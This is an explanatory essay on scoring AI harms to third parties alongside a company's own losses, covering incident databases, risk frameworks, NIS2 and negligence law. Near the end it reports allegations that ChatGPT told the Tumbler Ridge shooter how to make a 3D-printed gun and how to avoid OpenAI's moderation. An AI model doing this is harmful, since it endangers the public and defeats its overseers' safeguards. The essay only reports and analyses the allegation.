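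People agree more easily on the order of harms than on numerical scores for them. Vei and colleagues suggest that annotators may all consider bodily harm worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. Used alone, that order ignores severity within each type of harm, so it would rank a scraped knee as worse than a bookshop's bankruptcy.

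Their own method ranks the groups of victims rather than the injuries. They put the stakeholder groups in order of severity, find what share of the annotations for each type of harm involves each group, and plot those shares as a curve. The score is the area under the curve. With straight lines between the points, it works out to:

*score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ number of groups*

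Suppose there are only three groups, with businesses ranked 1, users 2 and vulnerable people 3. If 60% of the annotations for financial harm involve businesses, 30% users and 10% vulnerable people, the average rank is 1.5 and the score is 0.33. If the shares for physical harm are 10%, 30% and 60%, the average rank is 2.5 and the score is 0.67. The calculation does not include the size of the losses, so if a regulator ranks businesses lowest, a harm that mostly affects shops will score low even if it ruins them.

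Vei and colleagues found that political and physical harms scored highest in the AIAAIC data. The results were stable when they tried different orders for the groups, although completely reversing the order must reverse the ranking. The order is a moral judgement that anyone designing a third-party-centred scheme has to make. Khan and Prithula (2026) argue in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* that any harm taxonomy contains value judgements about "whose harm matters". They try to make their own taxonomy defensible by checking its categories against 11 ethical theories. On their reading, physical harm is the most consistently condemned across the theories (an average of 2.91 out of 3), while financial and occupational harm averages 1.91.

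An organization-centred ranking avoids comparing deaths with debts and insults only by leaving out any harm the company doesn't pay for. A regulator can avoid some of these comparisons by ranking harms within each category, so that shops' losses are compared with other financial losses and not with deaths.

### Victims in the records

Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held on 10 March 2025. The public suffered harm in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. These shares overlap because an incident can harm several groups. Where a big technology company had both developed and deployed the system, users suffered harm in 76% of incidents. Such a company could find many of its recorded victims by looking only at its own users, but it would miss the rest.

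In their review of earlier research, Allmendinger and colleagues make the broader claim that the people harmed are often third parties, groups or society rather than the system's users. They cite *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which traces publicly reported incidents from the failure that led to them to their effects on people and society. That study covers only generative AI, and Li and colleagues warn that their dataset is probably not representative of real-world harms in scope or frequency. The study is good evidence that reported generative AI incidents regularly harm non-users, but it can't show that non-users are most of the victims of AI in general.

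Allmendinger and colleagues' combined dataset is much larger, with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of them, and the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC supplied the other 2,872. About 43% (3,828) involved malicious actors or misuse, and in 1,706 of those cases the records named no organization that had provided or deployed the system. This is a serious problem for an organization-centred record, because no known company's losses can be scored. Richards and colleagues found that 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. In one, a caller used a synthetic copy of a man's voice to ask his parents for legal fees. The parents' loss is easy to record even though nobody knows whose software the caller used.

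The AIAAIC's figures on stakeholder groups call for more caution. Vei and colleagues report that human rights harms affected vulnerable groups 40 times and users 39 times, while investors hardly appeared under any type of harm. These counts come from 816 annotations made in March and April 2024. The annotations seem to be part of the testing that Abercrombie and colleagues describe, in which volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of just 39 incidents. If so, one heavily annotated incident could noticeably change the counts.

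All these records depend heavily on the press. In March 2023 more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Individual volunteers also influence what gets recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire. They suspected that the focus on police systems might reflect the interests of a few editors who had submitted many of the reports. Hoffmann adds that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely happen as separate incidents.

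*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that reporting favours acute, "legally actionable" and "media-legible" events over harms that are private, slow or so common that people accept them as normal. A company therefore should not simply copy its priorities from the percentages in a public database. Ranking harms by the company's own losses would not remove the bias, because those losses also depend on lawsuits and publicity. A private, slow harm is likely to be missing from both the database and the company's losses unless the company looks for victims itself, for instance by checking a random sample of its chatbot's answers.

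### What an engineer can do with a list of harms

Critics of lists of social harms often complain that an engineer cannot tell from "financial loss to a business" what to repair. Hoffmann addresses this by sorting incidents by how the harm came about, and discusses different remedies for each of six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that turn photographs into fake nudes | Bans on the use |
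| Misuse | Cloned celebrity voices making hateful remarks | Limits on outputs and on access |
| Attack | Prompts that get round a model's safeguards | Backup checks, so that no important output depends on one input |
| AI failure | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition | Testing, and complaints that a person reviews |
| Failure of human oversight | Staff who accept a machine's wrong suggestion | Better interfaces and real freedom to overrule it |
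| Integration harm | A working system that disrupts the place where it operates | Impact assessments before launch |

In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 89 involved AI failures such as errors, malfunctions and bias, by far the most common mechanism. Engineers can at least test for these. In the bookshop case, which is one such failure, the company could test the chatbot on shops known to be open and give owners a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the chatbot's answer. In Willoughby, where Google's error kept returning after it was fixed, the procedure would also need to check that the correction lasted.

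Integration harm is harder for engineers to address and makes a stronger case for starting with outsiders. After Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. A person waiting for the police would have no reason to blame the detector. It might be working exactly as its developer intended, leaving engineers nothing to repair, but a police chief could change how officers respond to the alerts or stop using the system.

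Public records are weakest on technical causes, because journalists seldom learn how a system works. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, used in the AI Incident Database, lets annotators label a technical cause as "known" or merely "potential". Labelling guesses this way is honest, but it doesn't replace an investigation. The chatbot company can learn from an incident report that a bookshop lost customers because of a false answer, but an engineer would need the company's own logs to find out where that answer came from.

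## The case for scoring both kinds of harm

A chatbot's mistake can harm both the company that runs it and third parties such as the bookshop, and the company can record both kinds of loss in its risk register. The main argument for doing so is that one can change without the other. In the example of the 200 shops wrongly reported as closed, the company's expected loss fell when lawsuits and press stories became less likely, but the shops lost as much as before. A register with only the company's losses would show an improvement, while a second column for the shops' losses would show that the chatbot was no better.

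Separate columns also help because people use the register for different purposes. A finance director setting a budget needs to know what a failure will cost the company, and a blended score hides both that figure and the shops' losses.

### Why an extra category may change nothing

A hypothetical company faces two equally likely failures. Failure A leaks its pricing plans. Failure B costs unrelated small businesses heavily but hardly affects the company. On OWASP's four business factors (financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violation), A scores 7, 4, 2 and 3, and B scores 1, 1, 2 and 0. The company then adds a fifth factor, "harm to others", and rates A at 1 and B at 7. Which failure ranks higher depends on how the company combines these scores.

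| Combining rule | Failure A | Failure B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of OWASP's four factors | 4.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Average of all five factors | 3.4 | 2.2 | A |
| Average of the company score and the outsider score | 2.5 | 4.0 | B |
| Higher of the company score and the outsider score | 4 | 7 | B |
| Highest single factor of the five | 7 | 7 | Tie |

Adding the fifth factor narrows the gap, but A still scores higher than B. On OWASP's bands, A is still medium and B is still low. B's score stays low because harm to others is only one factor in five, and the company's scores on the other four are low. If harm to others has weight *w* and each of the other factors has weight 1, the weighted totals are 16 + *w* for A and 4 + 7*w* for B. B scores higher only if *w* is greater than 2, that is, if harm to others counts more than twice as much as any other factor.

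The third and fourth rules reduce the company's four factors to a single score (4.0 for A and 1.0 for B) before comparing it with the outsider score, and B ranks higher under both. The last rule sounds like the fourth but gives a tie, because A's 7 for financial damage counts in full.

Taking the higher score keeps a low score from offsetting a high one, but it ignores the lower score. A failure that scored 7 in both columns would tie with B, although it would be just as bad for outsiders and far worse for the company. Using the lower score to break ties would fix this. The company should choose its rule before anyone scores a failure, because a manager who already knows the scores can pick the rule that puts a favoured project first.

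Four existing designs try to cover both kinds of harm, and they differ most in how much they say about this step.

### NIST's three groups of harm

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet. A diagram sorts examples into three groups, whose labels appear in *Framing AI risks*, a graphic that credits NIST:

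- **Harm to people** covers a person's civil liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society.
- **Harm to an organization** covers its business operations, its reputation, and security breaches or monetary loss.
- **Harm to an ecosystem** covers the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment.

These groups are based on the type of victim, not on the victim's relation to the company. "An organization" could be the chatbot company or the bookshop, so the lost sales of one would go in the same group as the legal bills of the other. To separate its own losses from outsiders' losses, a company would have to split the second group in two.

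NIST doesn't supply a combining rule. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter that introduces these harms, NIST warns that the people who may be harmed "are not always direct users of a system". But it does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and it gives priority to the risks the organization itself "determines to be highest". A company could therefore follow the framework, record failure B in detail and still fix failure A first.

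There is one exception. When, for example, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says that development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risks. This applies regardless of who suffers the harm or how well the product sells, but the company still has to judge what counts as severe. NIST is revising the framework, so the details may change.

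### Two assessments under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts the same text, has separate clauses for AI risk assessment and AI system impact assessment, and states that the order of its requirements does not reflect their importance. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives" found in ISO 31000. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the impact assessment must cover potential consequences for individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse.

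A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on how to do this. Its final draft defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organization considers the impacts on "individuals, groups of individuals and societies", a list that doesn't include businesses. The bookshop's owner and staff are individuals, so an assessor could record their lost income, but it is less obvious that the definition covers harm to a larger firm such as Wolf River Electric. The draft's definition of an interested party does include organizations that a decision affects, which gives a careful assessor a reason to count them.

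The company then feeds the results into its overall risk assessment. The draft says the company should document how it integrates the two but lets it choose the method. The second assessment could lose its purpose at this step. If the risk staff convert a bookshop's loss of a summer's trade into the probability that the shop will sue, they are again measuring the company's own losses. They can avoid this by giving the impact score its own column in the final register.

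### Duty of Care Risk Analysis

The *Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* (2021) is a public draft from the DoCRA Council, a non-profit. Under its three principles, the analysis must consider the interests of everyone the risk may harm, the organization must reduce risks to a level "that would not require a remedy to any party", and safeguards must not be more burdensome than the risks they protect against.

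The organization defines levels of harm for each party so that the same score means comparable harm. The levels are based on how much a party can tolerate rather than on money. This matters for small victims, because a $10,000 loss might be negligible for the chatbot company but close a bookshop. A FAIR estimate would count the two losses as equal.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2022) built a risk assessment method on these principles. Its guide uses the example of a fictional manufacturer that holds its customers' confidential product designs. The table summarises two of the manufacturer's scales.

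| Score | Manufacturer's unexpected loss | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Up to $1,000 | No customer loses a competitive advantage |
| 2, acceptable | Up to $10,000 | Concern, but nothing to correct (for example, a leak of well-encrypted files) |
| 3, unacceptable | Up to $500,000 | Harm that customers can repair without a major effort |
| 4, high | Up to $5 million | Customers must change their business significantly to recover |
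| 5, catastrophic | More than $5 million | All customers lose their competitive advantage |

The method scores four areas: the organization's mission (the benefit it provides to others), its operational objectives, its financial objectives, and its obligations to protect other people. It multiplies the highest of these scores by an "expectancy" score from 1 to 5, which reflects how common a threat is and how reliably existing safeguards would stop it.

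Salesforce's *Score Risks*, a training page made with CIS, shows how the last area can change a decision. An invented car company gives one weakness an expectancy of 2 and impacts of 4, 2, 4 and 5, with the 5 for obligations. The risk score uses the highest impact, so it is 2 × 5 = 10, which the company's scheme treats as unacceptably high. Without the obligations column, it would be 2 × 4 = 8. The sample rule in the CIS guide is to accept any risk below 9, so under that rule the company has to reduce this risk only because of the harm to others. If the company averaged the four impacts instead, the score would be 7.5, and it would accept the risk despite having recorded the harm.

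The second column can still leave out harm to third parties. CIS says that the "others" may be customers, the public or employees, depending on the business. Most of its sample obligations concern people with a relationship to the organization, such as patients, guests, donors and clients. For listed companies, the samples include protecting shareholders from avoidable losses. Only the examples for critical infrastructure mention the public. The chatbot company could adopt the method, define its obligations as protecting its users, and score the bookshop's loss as 1.

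The manufacturer's scale is also coarse, since unexpected losses of $11,000 and $500,000 both score 3. CIS acknowledge this "compression error" and warn that risk scores are only for ranking priorities, so a score of 10 does not mean twice as much risk as a score of 5. The same caution applies to the averages for failures A and B.

### Either kind of harm is enough under NIS2

NIS2 is the EU's directive on the security of network and information systems. Article 23 requires the organizations it covers to notify the authorities of significant incidents. Under Article 23(3), as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, an incident is significant if:

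- it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption of the organization's services or financial loss for the organization, or
- it has done, or could do, "considerable material or non-material damage" to other natural or legal persons.

The directive sets these out as points (a) and (b). A later EU regulation on the subject, reproduced in Springlex (2024), joins the two with "or", so a company cannot argue that an incident is insignificant merely because outsiders bore all the damage. This has the same effect as taking the higher of the two scores. The second condition also covers businesses, because a company is a legal person and lost income is arguably material damage. Both conditions include harm that an incident could cause but has not yet caused.

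A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due a month after the notification. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, says that one set of proposed amendments would change how companies file these notices but not the thresholds or deadlines.

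If failures A and B both resulted from security breaches at an organization that NIS2 covers, both might be reportable. The later regulation gives more specific criteria for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers and search engines. The criteria in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* include one about the organization's own trade secrets, which might cover A's pricing plans. Others include causing a death or considerable damage to someone's health. B's victims suffered neither, so an argument for reporting B would rely mainly on the directive's vaguer phrase "considerable material or non-material damage".

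The original bookshop failure probably falls outside NIS2. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong hasn't obviously compromised any of these. An error planted by an intruder would count, but even then the company might not tell the bookshop. Member states must ensure that organizations tell the recipients of their services how to respond to a significant threat, but the bookshop is not a recipient. The authorities may inform the public or require the company to do so.

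### What the second column costs

The obvious objection to scoring both kinds of harm is the extra work, which is difficult because the company has to find out about people it has no dealings with. To limit this work, ISO/IEC's draft suggests that a company can start with a brief impact assessment and do the full one only for systems that turn out to be high-risk. However, the company decides what "high-risk" means, and a chatbot that answers questions about shops could easily pass as harmless. The brief assessment would need at least one question about people who never use the system.

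CIS reduce the work by having staff score each class of asset once. The workbook then fills in those scores for every related risk. CIS also suggest judging harm to others by what regulators would consider a violation or a harm that needs correcting. A company then doesn't have to invent its own moral scale, but any gaps in the law carry over into its scores. If the law gives a shop no remedy for lost sales, a manager who follows this advice may conclude that the loss needs no correction and score it as acceptable. DoCRA allows a stricter approach, since it states in a footnote that organizations may assess risks to third parties for "extra-legal reasons".

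A written record of harm to outsiders could help a company in court, though its lawyers might object that it could also become evidence against the company. CIS argues that a company sued after a breach will have to demonstrate "due care" and can use its risk assessment to do so. The record should help if it shows that the company foresaw the harm and took reasonable precautions, but probably won't if the company did nothing. NIS2 addresses part of the lawyers' concern by providing that merely notifying the authorities does not increase a company's liability, but this protection does not cover everything in the company's own risk register.

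### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose the bookshop loses $10,000 and the company later pays it $4,000 in compensation. The shop ends up $6,000 worse off and the company $4,000, so the combined loss is still $10,000. If the register adds the shop's original loss to the company's payment, it shows $14,000.

The company can subtract the compensation from the shop's loss before adding the two figures, or it can keep the columns separate. Keeping them separate is safer for a forecast, because nobody knows in advance whether the shop will be paid. Taking the higher figure also avoids the error, since it gives $10,000.

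Some apparent double counting is really two separate losses. If newspapers report that the chatbot is ruining small shops and some of the company's customers leave, both the shops and the company lose sales. A fine, unlike compensation, goes to the state and leaves the shop $10,000 short. CIS notes that people sometimes treat fines and lawsuits as a measure of the impact on others, and rejects this because the organization pays them. Its rule of entering each loss under whoever bears it prevents most of the confusion.

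### When the columns disagree

If the company can afford to fix only one of failures A and B this year, it has to choose between them. In the CIS example, the manufacturer plans a $501,000 safeguard but accepts unexpected costs only up to $10,000. CIS call this an unreasonable budget increase and say the manufacturer can look for a cheaper safeguard or ask its executives to approve the money.

The $10,000 limit reflects what the manufacturer can comfortably absorb and doesn't account for what its customers could lose. On the manufacturer's scale, a cost of $501,000 falls just inside level 4, while the sample register scores the potential harm to others at 5. The safeguard could therefore be far over the limit and still be less burdensome than the harm. CIS recognise this problem and say that an organization that cannot afford to reduce its risks to an acceptable level may need to change how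 it operates, but the executives who make that decision also answer for the company's profits.

Outsiders have little say in these judgments. Under DoCRA, a company can use careful estimation, assumption, or "explicit or tacit agreement" with other parties to determine what risk they would accept. A bookshop owner who has never heard of the chatbot hasn't agreed to anything, so the company would have to rely on its own estimate.

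Defenders of two columns can answer that the conflict also exists with a single column, but is settled in the company's favour before anyone has discussed it. With two columns, an executive who puts A first does so knowing that B scored 7 for harm to outsiders. ISO/IEC's draft recommends assigning responsibility for approvals and escalation. A company could apply this by sending every failure that scores 6 or more for harm to outsiders to someone who does not control the product's budget.

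That person would still work for the company. NIS2 goes further by involving an outside authority, which would receive reports of both failures if both met the threshold. The authority also has limited staff, and the directive lets member states allow it to prioritise its supervision by risk. It would also have to choose between A and B, but it would have no profits at stake.

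## When a company owes strangers a duty to prevent injury

A regulator can act on a company's own report, but a stranger who wants compensation from a court has to sue and prove the case. If strangers usually win, a company that ranks failures by its own costs has to take their losses seriously. This is most likely to hold for bodily injury and property damage, because courts compensate them far more readily than purely financial losses such as the bookshop's.

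### What the injured person has to prove

According to *AI liability*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, a negligence claimant in English law must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. American lawyers divide the elements slightly differently but ask much the same questions.

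The 2018 Uber crash would have been a fairly easy case. Uber was testing a car on a public road, where people crossing are plainly foreseeable, so it owed pedestrians a duty of care. The victim's family could have argued that a careful company would not have tested a car that struggled to recognise jaywalkers, and that the victim would have lived if the car had braked in time. No court ruled on these arguments, because Uber settled with relatives within two weeks on undisclosed terms.

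To decide whether a defendant fell below the standard, judges weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the resulting injury. L is the victim's loss, regardless of how much of it the defendant ends up paying. The formula therefore has more in common with DoCRA's comparison of safeguards and risks than with a FAIR estimate.

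Suppose a company that runs delivery robots could fit better sensors for $30,000 a year. Without them, there is a 1% chance each year that a robot will injure a passer-by, causing $5 million in losses. P × L is $50,000, more than the sensors cost, so leaving them out is careless. But if only one injured person in three would sue and win, the company's own expected cost is about $16,700, and a manager who looked only at that figure would not buy the sensors. In this example, the company has a financial reason to meet the legal standard only if injured people recover their losses more than three times in five.

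### How the duty reached people without a contract

In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer or repairer generally owed a duty of care only to the other party to its contract. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a mail-coach driver whose coach had broken down, because the man responsible for maintaining it had contracted with the Postmaster General rather than the driver.

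*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) largely ended this rule in New York. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and it threw him out when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care, with or without a contract, if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

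The British equivalent is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held by three to two that the manufacturer would owe her a duty if her account was true. Lord Atkin argued that people must take care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. The parties later settled, and no court ruled on whether her account was true.

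MacPherson drove the car and Donoghue drank the ginger beer, so both were users. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended product liability to bystanders after a car lost its drive shaft and hit another car. The judges thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the product and choose a reputable manufacturer. This resembles the argument that harm to outsiders matters more because they have little choice about being exposed to it.

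*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) concerned a victim nobody could have expected. Railway guards helped a man board a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. The fireworks inside exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and lost, four votes to three. Cardozo, for the majority, held that the guards owed her no duty because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and that courts should limit liability by asking whether the carelessness was a close enough cause of the injury.

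The disagreement affects what a claim costs the company. A judge who follows Cardozo can dismiss an unforeseeable victim's claim before trial. Andrews treats the dispute as one about causation, which American courts often leave to a jury, and a company facing a jury has more reason to settle.

Section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, starts closer to Andrews's view. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm (including property damage) ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. Courts may decide that no duty exists in exceptional classes of cases, but they must give a reason of principle or policy. The *Restatement* binds a court only if that court adopts it.

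Courts can make exceptions to the duty even when harm to strangers is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer could foresee its workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but it refused to recognise a duty to the families, partly because so many possible claims would burden employers and the courts. A company whose chatbot has very many users could make a similar argument.

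### When somebody else does the harm

Strangers have a harder case when another person, rather than the company's product, directly injured them. Courts do not generally require anyone to control other people's behaviour, even when doing so would be easy. The main exceptions arise when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person, such as a parent's with a child or a prison's with its inmates.

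*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended this duty to psychotherapists. A patient told a therapist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a woman who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The duty applied even though Tarasoff was a stranger to the therapist.

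The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The child's family lost because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Under this rule, a threat against a whole neighbourhood creates a weaker duty to warn than a threat against one person, even though it may be worse.

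The lack of a special relationship does not protect a defendant who helped to cause the danger. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be liable to a pedestrian the friend hits, because lending the car was itself careless. Lawsuits over chatbots often depend on whether the company helped to cause the danger or only failed to prevent it.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

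*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* applies the English rules to AI harm that nobody intended. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges may well consult it because very few AI cases have reached them.

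The taskforce expects companies in the AI supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. A stranger has no contract with them and would usually have to sue in negligence. The table draws on *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who was on the expert group behind the taskforce's legal statement, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), and A&O Shearman.

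| Defendant | Taskforce's view | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user of AI | Likely to be liable | Was the harm foreseeable? |
| Developer of a narrow tool, such as software that reads medical scans | May owe a duty | Should it have known that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to spot, and harmful? |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses | Was this particular use foreseeable? |
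| Developer or deployer of AI that acts autonomously | Highly likely to be liable | Were acts of this kind foreseeable? |
| Developer or deployer of AI that a bad actor misuses | Unlikely to be liable | Was the AI obviously dangerous, or should the company have used its power to stop the misuse? |

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) also presents the statement as good news for victims, who have remedies even without a special AI law. The third row is less encouraging for strangers, because people can use a general-purpose model for so many things that a claimant may struggle to show its developer should have foreseen the particular use. But the barrister Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that such a developer may owe a duty when foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

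A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to the people their products harm but unable to pass the cost on to the developer of the underlying model. This weakens the claim that harm to others also ends up harming the company that can prevent it. If a medical app injures someone because of a fault in a general-purpose model, the app's developer may have to pay compensation even though only the model's developer can repair the fault.

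#### Duties that a company cannot hand to a supplier

Some organizations have a "non-delegable" duty, meaning they remain responsible even if they hire someone else to do the work. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this subject in the final version. Its example is a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) therefore advises health providers to secure strong indemnities in their contracts.

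Most of these duties protect patients and employees, who are not strangers to the organization. The exception on Mandagere's list is the duty of those whose operations on a highway endanger other road users. This duty could conceivably help a pedestrian hit by a contractor's robot during roadworks, but not most outsiders.

#### When the AI itself makes the decision

Another person's free decision can break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and an injury. The taskforce compares AI developers with a knife manufacturer, which surely knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does. A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. They cite *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker had created a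 danger by selling a ship likely to end up in a hazardous Bangladeshi breaking yard. The taskforce accepts that a developer could be liable on similar grounds but expects such cases to be rare.

A company cannot rely on the same argument when its AI acts on its own. The taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Nobody can be *vicariously* liable for an AI, as an employer is for an employee, because an AI is not a legal person. The claimant has to show that someone who built, supervised or used the AI was at fault.

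The exception for unforeseeable acts could still exclude many AI injuries from this rule, since the taskforce regards the unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs as one of the main difficulties with AI. The outcome depends on how precisely a court defines "acts of the kind in question". Most victims would lose if a developer had to foresee the exact manoeuvre that sent a robot into a cyclist, but most would win if it only had to foresee that the robot might swerve into somebody. English precedent favours the broader approach. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy who was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded won his case because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps unattended, even though the explosion was not. But Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed.

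A claimant does not have to prove carelessness under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A pedestrian hit by a defective robot could use the Act, but someone injured by a chatbot's advice probably could not. If the Act does not apply and nobody is at fault, the injured stranger bears the loss, or as Freshfields quote the taskforce, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act treats software. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put this into national law.

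### Suits by people who never used the chatbot

The clearest recent win for third parties was against Tesla. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The claims against Tesla were for defective design and inadequate warnings. In August 2025 a jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at 33%, then added $200 million in punitive damages. This made Tesla liable for about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

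Strangers who sue a chatbot company over harm done by another person have to address that person's role in causing it. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the son's delusions about her.

The largest group of claims concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which the shooter killed eight people and injured dozens. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it.

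Teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

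OpenAI responded that month with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The motions were still pending in early December. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT should become public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Her reasons, reported in Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026), concern secrecy and do not settle whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

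OpenAI has a reasonable argument that *Tarasoff* does not fit this case. A therapist has clinical training and knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's staff were reading messages from someone they had never met. If companies had to report every violent conversation, the police would receive many harmless ones, and people might stop confiding in chatbots. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made a similar objection about therapy. The plaintiffs can answer that the staff had already judged this account dangerous enough to ban. But the plaintiffs may still have to show that the messages pointed to an identifiable victim.

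Besides negligence, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT told her how to make a 3D-printed gun and how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. If so, OpenAI contributed to the danger through its product, as the lender of the car does. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence of care, but a court would also want to know how ChatGPT answered the requests it did not refuse.

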